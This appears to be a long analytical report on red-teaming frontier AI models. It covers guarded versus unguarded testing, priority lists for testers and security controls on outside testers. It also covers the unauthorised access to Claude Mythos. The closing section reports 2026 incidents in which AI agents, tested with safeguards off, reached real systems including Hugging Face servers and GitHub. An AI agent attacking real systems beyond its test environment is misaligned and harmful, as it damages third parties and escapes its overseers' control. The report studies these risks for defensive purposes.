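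Clinicians could also make the opposite mistake and pass a product that should fail. Suppose the guarded version had only said that it couldn't assist, as GPT-4 did with the mirtazapine question. The unguarded model might still give excellent advice, but a teenager who had already taken the tablets would get none of it. A clinician should fail the product for this, however good the unguarded model's advice is. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's guidance for red-teamers includes the question of whether the model refuses to give answers that enable self-harm. Clinicians can answer that question for the product only by testing the guarded version.

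Sometimes the patient's answer comes from a different model than the one the clinician tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent requests classed as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifiers treated a patient's question about a drug as chemistry, Opus 4.8 would have answered it, and a clinician who tested Fable 5 with the classifiers off would have graded an answer the patient never saw.

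The clinician should also ask the question as a patient would. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* reports on a language model that answered questions about 80 fictional patients, with each question worded three ways, for a patient, a general doctor and a specialist. The model made safety-critical errors most often with the patient's wording, mostly because it underestimated how urgent the case was. A doctor who types in medical shorthand may therefore get a safer answer than the patient would.

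One answer of each kind is not enough, because a model can respond differently to the same words. If the guarded version handles the overdose question well 20 times out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 2,000 good answers, the limit would be about 0.15%. The Ash researchers ran 2,000 tests per model in each area of harm, which is practical with an automated judge but not with a panel of doctors. Clinicians could grade a random sample and check how often their grades match the automated judge's, particularly on the answers it passed as safe.

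## Priority lists and open-ended testing

Before red-teaming begins, developers usually write a priority list of the risk areas and questions that testers must cover first. Testers look for other risks only if there is time for open-ended testing, and they will probably miss problems outside their own field. A virologist testing a model for weapons risks, for example, may not notice that it gives bad advice about a baby's fever. When the model has no guardrails, the choice of what to test also affects how much dangerous material the exercise produces, because the model will answer questions on and off the list.

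### How a developer makes the list

Most of the public information about this process comes from OpenAI. Ahmad and colleagues start with threat modelling, a structured way to work out what harm could occur, who might cause it, and which possibilities deserve the most attention. OpenAI considers where early tests suggest a new model has become more capable, where earlier models broke its content policies, and how it expects people to use the product. For example, if a model's chemistry scores rose sharply in early tests, chemistry would probably move up the list.

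Red-teaming priorities differ between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI emphasised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people.

A threat model is easier to test if it describes a specific attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies and found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or the steps that could lead to harm. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a large company network with up-to-date software and strong login protection. Meta lists abilities that would make this attack possible, so testers know what to look for.

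*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that choosing among automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials also involves assumptions about the attacker. A virologist who probes a model resembles a trained attacker, while the students in the virus trial resembled untrained ones. If a developer writes only "biology" on its list, testers don't know which kind of attacker it is worried about.

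Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area with questions or hypotheses about who might be harmed, how, and by whom. The following entries are paraphrased from OpenAI's illustrative list.

| Area | Questions for testers |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences | What can the model do, and does it make dangerous work faster, cheaper or more accurate, or reduce the expertise someone needs? Where could its limitations cause harm if people rely on it? |
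| Cybersecurity | How could attackers and defenders use the model? Does it add to the risks from targeted phishing, or from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities? |
| Medicine | What are the model's abilities and limitations in healthcare? Has it become more overconfident? Does it invent more citations? |
| Tool use | Where do tools such as a web browser make the model riskier, for instance by letting it carry out purchases? |
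| Violence and self-harm | Does the model refuse to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm? |

The last question requires a guarded model, whereas refusals get in the way of the questions about science and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's own teams usually write the first list because they see the early results and know how the company developed the model. Outside experts then refine the list or add to it. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the process, reports that outside testers of its o1 models covered jailbreaks, requests for help planning attacks, the natural sciences, and the models' ability to do AI research. OpenAI also uses the first list to decide which experts to recruit, so if its staff overlook an area, the outside team may include nobody who knows enough to add it.

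### From instructions to repeatable tests

Testers receive the list as part of their instructions, which may also describe the model, its safeguards and how to report findings. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. For more structured tests, it may specify the areas to test, the threat models and the format of the results in advance. A chat window also leaves testers freer to explore than a data-labelling screen that takes them through set tasks.

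*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and identified 13 ways their instructions and set-up varied. Some organisers simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk area and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

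They then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations such as Anthropic and UK AISI, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An automated attacker then used each of the 45 versions against five open-weight models. Overall, it succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with moderately specific ones, and 17.3% with the most specific. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm.

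On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31). A red team's results therefore partly reflect its instructions, and two models' results are hard to compare if their testers had different instructions. Feffer and colleagues attribute some of the effect to refusals, because one heavily guarded model blocked more attempts when the instructions named a severe physical harm. If they are right, specific instructions should be less of a drawback when the model is unguarded.

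The experiment used automated attackers, and human experts might respond differently to the same instructions. A single model also judged all the answers. More importantly for open-ended testing, the success rate measures how often attempts worked, not how many different flaws they exposed. Broad instructions could expose more flaws even where fewer attempts work.

OpenAI tells red-teamers to record their findings, usually in a set format. A record often includes the prompt, the answer, the risk area, and a severity rating with reasons. The company then checks whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, it decides whether to write a new policy or change how the model behaves.

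These records can become automated tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests based on the ones its testers had used. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's instructions had refused each request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy.

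OpenAI can repeat such an automated test on later models much more cheaply than it can bring the experts back. A problem that someone found by exploring then becomes a standard item on the next list. However, the automated test mostly covers variations on a known flaw, so a developer that relied only on these tests would gradually stop finding new kinds of problems.

### Dividing 200 expert hours

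An invented example shows what a developer gives up by reserving time for open-ended testing. Suppose it has 200 expert hours and five areas on its list. Each area contains one serious flaw, and an expert who works on that area has a 0.02 chance of finding the flaw in any given hour. The chance of missing it for *h* hours in a row is 0.98ʰ, so the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.98ʰ

If the developer spends 40 hours on each area, it has a 55% chance of finding the flaw there, but only about a 5% chance of finding all five flaws. Raising the chance to 90% in even one area would take 114 hours, more than half the budget.

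If the developer instead keeps 40 hours free, each listed area gets 32 hours, and the chance of finding its flaw falls to 48%. If the experts use the free hours to search an unlisted area that contains a flaw, they have a 55% chance of finding it. The expected number of flaws found then rises slightly, from 2.8 to 2.9.

That gain depends on which area the experts choose. Let *q* be the chance that they pick an unlisted area that contains a flaw. The expected total is then 2.38 + 0.55*q*, compared with 2.77 if they spend every hour on the list. Free time gives a higher total only if *q* is above about 0.7, which is a high success rate for people searching for something nobody has thought of. But a developer might reasonably value an unlisted flaw more highly, because no later test is likely to catch it. If it counts as much as two listed flaws, *q* needs to be only about 0.35.

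Experts who don't know where to look should divide their time. Suppose exactly one of four unlisted areas contains a flaw. Experts who spend all 40 hours in one area chosen at random have a 14% chance of finding it, compared with 18% if they spend 10 hours in each. The first hours in an area are the most useful, because later hours add nothing if the experts have already found the flaw. For the same reason, a smaller reserve is easier to justify. If all flaws count equally, reducing the free hours from 40 to 20 lowers the necessary *q* from about 0.7 to 0.56.

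Real testing is less regular than the formula, because experts may get better at finding flaws as they learn how a model behaves, or they may run out of ideas. Experts with the same training may also overlook the same flaw, in which case extra hours add less than the formula predicts. That is a reason to bring in different people for the free hours.

### Why developers use lists

The strongest reason to use a priority list is that it lets experts test a subject in depth. If OpenAI had asked its ChatGPT Agent panel to cover five subjects instead of only biology in 21 to 35 hours, the experts would probably have learned little about any of them.

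Giving testers more freedom doesn't necessarily make them explore more widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) examines six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chat. Organisers often chose broad goals, hoping for varied results, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Participants recruited online or at public events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Subject-matter experts usually had more time and fewer restrictions, and sometimes received models without safeguards, so they were better placed to explore difficult areas.

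Lists also make results easier to compare. A developer that asks two successive models the same questions can see whether the second is more capable. Scores are harder to compare when experts choose their own tasks, as the ChatGPT Agent panel did.

Finally, a priority list can limit how much hazardous material an exercise produces. Before anyone uses an unguarded model, the developer can decide which dangerous questions are worth asking and how detailed the answers need to be. An expert who explores freely may get a dangerous answer on a subject that nobody had planned to handle securely. This is a good reason to restrict open-ended work with unguarded models in biology and chemistry, but a much weaker one in areas such as medical errors, where the output is rarely useful to an attacker.

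### What lists miss

Companies may miss the same risks because they focus on similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four risk areas. These typically came from a short list that covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. There are good reasons to prioritise these risks, but most companies did not explain why they had left others out.

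Research also covers some kinds of harm more than others. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and related methods. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that the team considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. A developer that based its priority list on published research would inherit this imbalance.

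Testers sometimes find problems that developers had not anticipated. Red-teamers who tested GPT-4o's speech features found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests to detect departures from the approved voices. The second group of Bing chat testers also found risks that weren't on their list. A good list can therefore be a starting point for discovery if testers may depart from it.

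The other main objection is that a developer that writes the list chooses what outsiders will examine. It may want to avoid subjects that could delay a release. Even a developer acting in good faith may omit risks that its engineers did not think of while building the model. The engineers can also train the model to refuse the listed questions, which improves its test results without necessarily making it safer elsewhere.

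The developer also has a say in what counts as a problem. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. Testers who work for clients can face similar limits. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming or was closely related to it. Two of them said that clients' needs or internal assignments determined what they tested, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

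### Ways to look beyond the list

The simplest remedy is to reserve time for open-ended testing. In the 200-hour example, each listed area then loses seven or eight percentage points, which seems a reasonable trade for some chance of finding a problem that nobody expected. But open-ended time won't help much if every expert has the same background or if testers spend it on easy targets. A developer could pay testers by the hour instead of by the finding, and recruit a few people with expertise outside the list. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues suggest another option, untried in the six exercises they reviewed, of giving members of the public open-ended instructions and more generous resources, with experts on hand to judge the results.

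Automation might reduce the work needed for wide searches. In 2024, OpenAI reported that automated red-teamers could generate large numbers of attacks but tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. It developed a method that rewarded attacks for being both effective and different from earlier ones. Newer models may be better at finding such attacks, though someone still has to specify what the system should look for.

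Governments could also write part of the list. They may know from classified intelligence what particular groups are attempting and where past weapons programmes got stuck, and they don't profit from a model's release. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests that tests involving national security may need a secure environment and officials with the right clearance. It also recommends giving outside evaluators versions of a model without safeguards. US nuclear specialists test Claude, which shows that such an arrangement is practical in at least one field.

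A classified list is probably the best way to test for threats that a company cannot know about, but it is a poor substitute for the other items on a priority list. Outsiders cannot check what officials have left out, and a security agency is unlikely to be the best judge of whether a chatbot gives safe advice about a child's medicine. Government testers can also still depend on the developer. For instance, UK AISI tried its GPT-5.5 jailbreak on requests that OpenAI supplied.

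A third option is to let independent evaluators set their own scope. Irregular does this in part by using its own private hacking challenges, which the developer doesn't write. But evaluators still tend to test what they know best, and the developer usually controls which version of the model they get and for how long. Results are also harder to compare when evaluators choose different questions. A sensible compromise is to run a fixed set of tests on every model, let evaluators decide how to use the remaining time, and give them the right to report what they could not cover.

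### Written commitments and stated scope

Companies have made almost no binding promises to look for unknown risks in this way. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in a study published in December 2025 and later revised. One criterion was whether a company's framework committed it to having outsiders search for unknown risks before a model's release. To score highly, the company also had to explain why the testers had enough time, resources, access and expertise.

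Eleven of the 12 companies scored 0%. Amazon scored 10%, which under the scoring rules means it had barely acknowledged the issue. Scores for open-ended testing by companies' own staff were hardly better. Amazon, NVIDIA and G42 each scored 10%, and the other nine scored 0%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had written its framework with help from SaferAI.

These scores measure written commitments in the frameworks, not what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 0%, although OpenAI has described its open-ended testing in detail elsewhere and Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for such work because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeats. Their assessment predates the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in February 2026.

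Still, the missing commitments matter because a company under pressure to release a model can drop a voluntary exercise without breaking a promise. OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and described its existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues gave the later version no credit for such a commitment. Meta scored much better, at 63%, for monitoring new risks after release, when the public already has the model.

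In 2023, the UK government explained why companies should not rely on fixed tests alone. It doubted that anyone could define a set of tests that would reliably detect even known risks. It therefore suggested that companies also consider worrying and unexpected results from exploratory work. Judging by the scores, this optional guidance seems to have had little effect on the frameworks.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that when companies and policymakers present red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk, this "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. The US government's 2023 definition of red-teaming, for example, did not specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part or how they should report the results, so a company could satisfy it with anything from a thorough investigation to an afternoon of easy questions.

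They see some value in red-teaming, because in all six exercises they studied it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object that outsiders often can't tell what the testers looked for. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the exercises. None of the six led to a decision not to release the model.

The 200-hour example shows why the scope of testing matters when testers find nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an area contains a serious flaw. If experts search it for 40 hours without finding one, the chance falls to about 31%, because a search of that length misses a real flaw 45% of the time. If nobody searches the area, the chance stays at 50%. If a company announces only that experts tested its model and found no serious flaws, the reader can't tell which figure applies.

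Feffer, Sinha and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer. Before testing, organisers should state which version of the model they will use, which safeguards are on, which threat they are testing for and why it takes priority. They should also record the testers' expertise, time, computing power and instructions. Afterwards, they should report what they found and name any significant areas they knowingly left untested.

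Some of this information could help an attacker, particularly the exact prompts. If organisers can't publish their instructions, Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest describing them using the 13 features from the review, such as how specific the subject was and whether testers received examples. Outsiders could then judge the scope without seeing the sensitive details. Naming a whole area that nobody tested would usually give an attacker little help, so security is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

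## Security risks from people with access

Red-teamers could help an attacker by publishing too much detail, but a tester could also misuse the model, a thief could take over a tester's account, or notes from the exercise could leak. These risks involve different people and need different precautions, and some of the damage is much easier to repair than the rest.

### Misuse of the model

The most direct risk is that someone with access uses an unguarded model to do harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. An intruder with a stolen password or a colleague who borrowed the tester's account could also misuse the model.

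In cybersecurity, someone misusing access to the model needs little more than the account and a target. In biology, they also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Many of the experts developers recruit have that skill, so the people best qualified to judge a dangerous answer may also be the best able to use it. However, they already know much of what the model could tell them about their own subject, so access may help them more in other fields, for instance if a virologist asks for help with hacking.

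The danger also depends on whether the person uses the model through an interface or has its weights. A developer that provides an interface can record prompts, limit their number and close the account. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own computers indefinitely, train it further and pass copies to others, and the developer may never find out. Refusal training offers little protection once someone has the weights, because they can remove it by fine-tuning. Stealing an ordinary model's weights can therefore be nearly as serious as stealing a helpful-only model's.

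Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets separate goals for the two problems. Its "security" goals are to prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models, while its "safeguards" goals are to prevent dangerous use of the models, both through Anthropic's products and inside the company. A company could meet its security goals and still fail to prevent dangerous use, because a tester can misuse a model without touching its weights.

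### Leaks of answers, weaknesses and trade secrets

A model's hazardous answers can also leak by accident. A tester might lose a laptop, send a report to the wrong address or publish too much detail in a paper. Whoever finds the material can use it without access to the model, and closing accounts doesn't get it back.

A red team's records may be more dangerous than the model's answers alone, because an expert's notes show which answers were right and how serious each one was. If the notes also correct the model's mistakes, a thief gets a better guide than the model would have given.

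Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that few people know about can speed up misuse. A tester could leak it through carelessness or sell it, or an intruder could steal it from the developer's reporting system. The jailbreak is useful only to an attacker with access to a product that still has the flaw. Testers who can inspect the safety classifiers or fine-tune the model learn the most about such flaws, according to Charnock and colleagues, so their records would be the most useful to an attacker.

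The damage is usually temporary because the developer can patch the flaw, as OpenAI did with the seven universal attacks that UK AISI found. Ahmad and colleagues recommend controlling the information, restricting access to it, and responsible disclosure, which usually means reporting a flaw privately so that the developer can fix it before others learn of it. Responsible disclosure works poorly for open-weight models because patches don't reach downloaded copies.

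Trade secrets mostly matter to the developer and its competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with detailed output data may be able to work out parts of a model's design, such as its size. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Secrets about a developer's security also matter to the public, because they could help someone steal the model's weights. Such a theft would normally require a break-in or an insider with much deeper access than a chat window provides.

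### Harm to testers and unfair advantages

Red-teamers spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can make people less productive or cause psychological harm, and they are most concerned about members of marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. These precautions probably matter more with an unguarded model, which produces disturbing material almost every time it is asked to. Confidentiality agreements should also allow testers to discuss the work with a counsellor.

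Ahmad and colleagues also worry about "picking early winners". Many red-teamers are researchers or have business interests, and early access gives them a head start on their rivals. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors partly address this problem. The published excerpts forbid assessors from using confidential information, commercially or otherwise, for anything except the contracted work. Such a clause can stop a company from copying a model's answers into its own product, but the company's staff will still know what the next model can do months before their competitors.

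### Controls on people and accounts

Charnock and colleagues list technical, legal and physical controls that developers could borrow from other industries. The table below matches these and similar controls to the risks they reduce.

| Control | Risks it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Deliberate misuse, leaks or theft by a tester | Doesn't stop an intruder who uses a vetted person's account |
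| Confidentiality agreement | Leaks of answers, weaknesses and trade secrets; commercial use of early access | Relies on the threat of legal action, usually after the damage |
| Temporary account | Misuse after the test ends, including by someone with an old password | No protection during the test |
| Least privilege (only the access a task requires) | Every kind of misuse and leak, by limiting what one person can reach | Too little access can hide a dangerous ability |
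| Logging | Misuse, through detection and deterrence; also helps trace leaks | Works only if someone reads the logs, which may themselves contain hazardous answers |
| Structured access | Theft of weights | The tester can still misuse the model through the interface |
| On-site work | Copying of documents and answers | Expensive, and people remember what they read |
| Secure enclave | Exposure of weights to testers, or of testers' questions to the developer | Slow and awkward for large models; doesn't stop harmful use of the answers |

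Vetting applies to organisations as well as individuals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that assessors show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it, and that outside assessors provide sufficient security guarantees, particularly when they test models with fewer safeguards than the release version. A developer learns little about individual employees from checking a company's procedures, so it also needs to know which people will use the accounts.

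Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with assessors treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require the company's approval before assessors publish. This should cover the answers of a helpful-only version, which is normally never released to the public. However, one excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. That limit may be reasonable for most business information, but a dangerous laboratory procedure will still be dangerous after two years. Confidentiality agreements for unguarded tests in biology or chemistry should therefore have no time limit.

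Under least privilege, a developer might switch off the biology classifiers for a biologist and leave the cyber classifiers on. The biologist could still do the work, while someone who stole the account would get less help with hacking. Limiting access by subject is harder with a helpful-only model, because the training that removed its refusals affects every subject. The developer would have to add classifiers for the subjects outside the test.

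On-site work can include a supervised document room, escorts for visitors and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. A secure enclave is meant to provide similar protection with technology. This sealed part of a computer can process data without revealing it to the computer's owner. In principle, a tester could examine a model there without being able to copy it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient for large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. They also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

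### The conflict over records

Logging is hard to reconcile with secrecy when the tester is a government agency. A weapons specialist who asks a model about a particular material may reveal that the material matters, so the agency would want the developer to keep no record of the question. OpenAI says it offers outside evaluators "zero-data retention where needed". But a developer without records is much less likely to notice a tester misusing the model.

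Some checks are still possible under zero data retention. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a zero-retention system analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. An automated monitor could raise an alarm during a conversation, but nobody could search old conversations for a pattern. The alarm would also be of limited use in a test of a model without safeguards, because legitimate questions look as dangerous as malicious ones. A reviewer has to compare the questions with the test plan to tell them apart.

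In 2026, Anthropic needed stored records to find out what AI agents had done during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that the company found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 stored test sessions. In August it identified sessions that this review had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify the four affected evaluations.

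Storing records doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them in time. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that one incident from April had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

One compromise is for the tester to keep the records. Anthropic announced a version of this for business customers in September 2026, after complaints that its retention rules made its best models hard to use with sensitive information. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Help Net Security adds that the customer holds the encryption keys and receives the alerts, and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. According to The Stack, customers also set their own retention policies.

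In a government test, this arrangement is weak because the agency polices itself. If the testers can read the alerts and delete the records, the system offers no protection against them. Someone outside the testing team should hold the keys and review the alerts, a practice known as separation of duties. The agency should also agree to keep the records for a minimum period, since even three months would barely have been enough for the April incident.

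Another option is automated monitoring that leaves no record. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. This protects the agency's secrets better than storing old prompts, but it gives up the chance to discover misuse later. If the technology becomes practical, a monitor inside a secure enclave might combine the two approaches by keeping the text sealed and releasing only an alert.

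A simpler compromise is for the developer to record only the account, the time and the number of prompts, without seeing the prompts themselves. The government agency doing the testing stores the full text where testers can't delete it, and a security officer outside the team has access. Suppose each tester plans to send about 50 prompts a day. If one account sends 600 on a Sunday, the developer can suspend it and ask the officer to compare the text with the test plan.

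A careful tester could still hide a few improper questions among the legitimate ones, so the officer should also read a random sample. If the officer reads a tenth of all prompts and a tester asks *k* improper questions, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance of sampling at least one improper question is 19% if someone asks two and 88% if they ask twenty. Sampling would therefore probably catch someone using the model to plan a whole project, but not someone who needed only one or two answers. The officer would also have to recognise the question as improper, which takes expertise and a detailed test plan.

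These precautions don't help if the agency itself wants to misuse the model, for instance in its own hacking operation. The developer can limit the number of prompts and close the accounts when the test ends, but it has to trust the agency about what the prompts contain.

### Known cases of unauthorised access

The clearest case of access through a testing partner involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, earlier that month. The group reportedly still had access when the article appeared. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says that screenshots and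 a live demonstration supported the account.

One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at an outside company. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. The reports don't mention any cyberattacks, and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites. Monitoring only for harmful requests would not have detected the group, but checking who was using the model might have.

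Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of access beyond them. It does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders can't tell when the access ended or what it changed in response. The reports describe use of Mythos, not possession of its weights, and they don't describe it as a helpful-only model. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* calls the version that partner companies used "unguarded" but doesn't specify which safeguards were missing.

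Information from an earlier breach at Mercor, one of Reflection's red-teaming contractors, reportedly helped the group. Tom's Hardware reports that thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including job candidates' personal information, and that Meta paused its contracts with the company. A leak from one contractor may therefore have weakened the security of a model that another contractor was testing. A developer that vets each partner separately could easily miss this risk.

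David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak of Mythos was almost bound to happen. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of people within them probably had access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. A simple calculation supports his reasoning. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking access or losing control of an account, independently of the others. With *N* people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

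1 − 0.999ᴺ

Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a security breach. The chance of at least one breach is then 0.7% for a panel of seven experts and 86% for 2,000 people. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would lower the 86% only to 63%, whereas cutting the number of people to 200 would lower it to 18%. The example suggests that a small expert panel is much easier to secure than a programme for dozens of companies. Anthropic's programme nevertheless grew to about 200 organisations by late May, according to IBTimes UK.

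Contractors have also been given a less guarded model because a safeguard was missing, without any unauthorised access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the company's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Such gaps are a security risk because a developer can't apply special controls to unguarded access that it doesn't know it has given.

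Anthropic also suffered an intrusion in October 2026, through business software from an outside supplier. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), whose headline blames another AI for the attack, reports that the intruder reached parts of the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said the intruder did not reach user messages, source code or model weights. It cut off access and disabled the software the same day. If that account is accurate, the separation between business systems and models limited the damage.

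None of these cases is known to have involved a helpful-only model. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have access to such models and companies may not detect or disclose every breach. The clearest recent change to the rules for testing partners came after the incidents with AI agents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

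### Whether other industries' practices are enough

In January 2026, three months before the Mythos report, Charnock and colleagues argued that practices already routine in other industries, such as personnel screening, escorts and on-site document rooms, could likely reduce the security risks of outside testing. Their sources include a US banking regulator and Britain's medicines regulator.

The Mythos case apparently began with one person's legitimate access, a problem that individual accounts, least privilege and logging are supposed to contain. Anthropic hasn't said which of these controls the supplier used, so the case doesn't refute them. They may not work well enough, or nobody may have applied them properly. The October intrusion is more consistent with the claim that security controls work, since the attacker apparently couldn't get from ordinary business systems to the weights.

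But the comparison with other industries has limits. A bank's auditor sees confidential records, whereas a tester with an unguarded model has a working tool that could help with an attack. Laboratories that store dangerous viruses are a closer comparison, but copies of a leaked answer can't be counted the way vials can. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may lack staff with the time and experience to run these controls. They suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison for each evaluation, which should reduce negotiation somewhat but won't replace experienced security staff.

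They also argue that the benefits of outside testing might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often choose it when no law requires it. These choices are decent evidence that the benefits outweigh the risk to trade secrets and the loss of staff time, because the company bears both itself. They are much weaker evidence that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, because most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people.

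The claim is most convincing for weights and accounts, because a developer can restrict and later revoke access to them, and for safeguard weaknesses, which it can usually repair. It is least convincing for hazardous answers, because testers can remember them even after returning every document. The best protection against this is to produce fewer hazardous answers. A developer can tell its experts to stop once an answer shows that the model has the ability being tested, and to record a rating instead of the full text wherever a rating is enough.

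## Security risks from AI agents tested with safeguards off

Vetting and contracts reduce the risk that a tester will misuse an unguarded model, but they don't affect what the model itself does. Many tests now involve AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In a typical cyber evaluation, testers tell the agent to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range, and retrieve a secret piece of text. The testers have often switched off the classifiers that would block such an attack. If the agent can reach the internet from the test environment, it may attack real systems, even when every tester is trustworthy.

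This happened several times in 2026. Each incident required a way for the agent to reach real systems, an agent that used it, and the absence of any safeguard that would have stopped the agent in time. The possible causes are therefore poor isolation, the model's own conduct and missing safeguards. If *r* is the chance that an agent can reach real systems during a test, *t* the chance that it then takes harmful action there, and *m* the chance that nothing stops it, the chance of an incident is

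*r* × *t* × *m*

Eliminating any of the three would prevent the incident, so disputes about the "real" cause are mostly about which one testers can most reliably reduce.

### What the agents reached

Most of the public evidence comes from the organisations involved. The table below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), UK AISI's *Incident Report* and a 2026 OpenAI post about its outside testing partners. Two of the tests took place in environments run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Reflection's model.

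| Test | Switched off or missing | What the agents reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation, July | Classifiers and other product safeguards; monitoring of the chain of thought | OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; an alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to the source |
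| Anthropic's evaluations with Irregular, from April | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its stored test records from 23 July |
| OpenAI's evaluation with Irregular, reported on 29 July | "Reduced" safeguards, not itemised | One real website | Irregular told OpenAI |
| UK AISI's evaluation, 25–28 July | Cyber classifiers | People and services on the open internet, mainly on the software platform GitHub | The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

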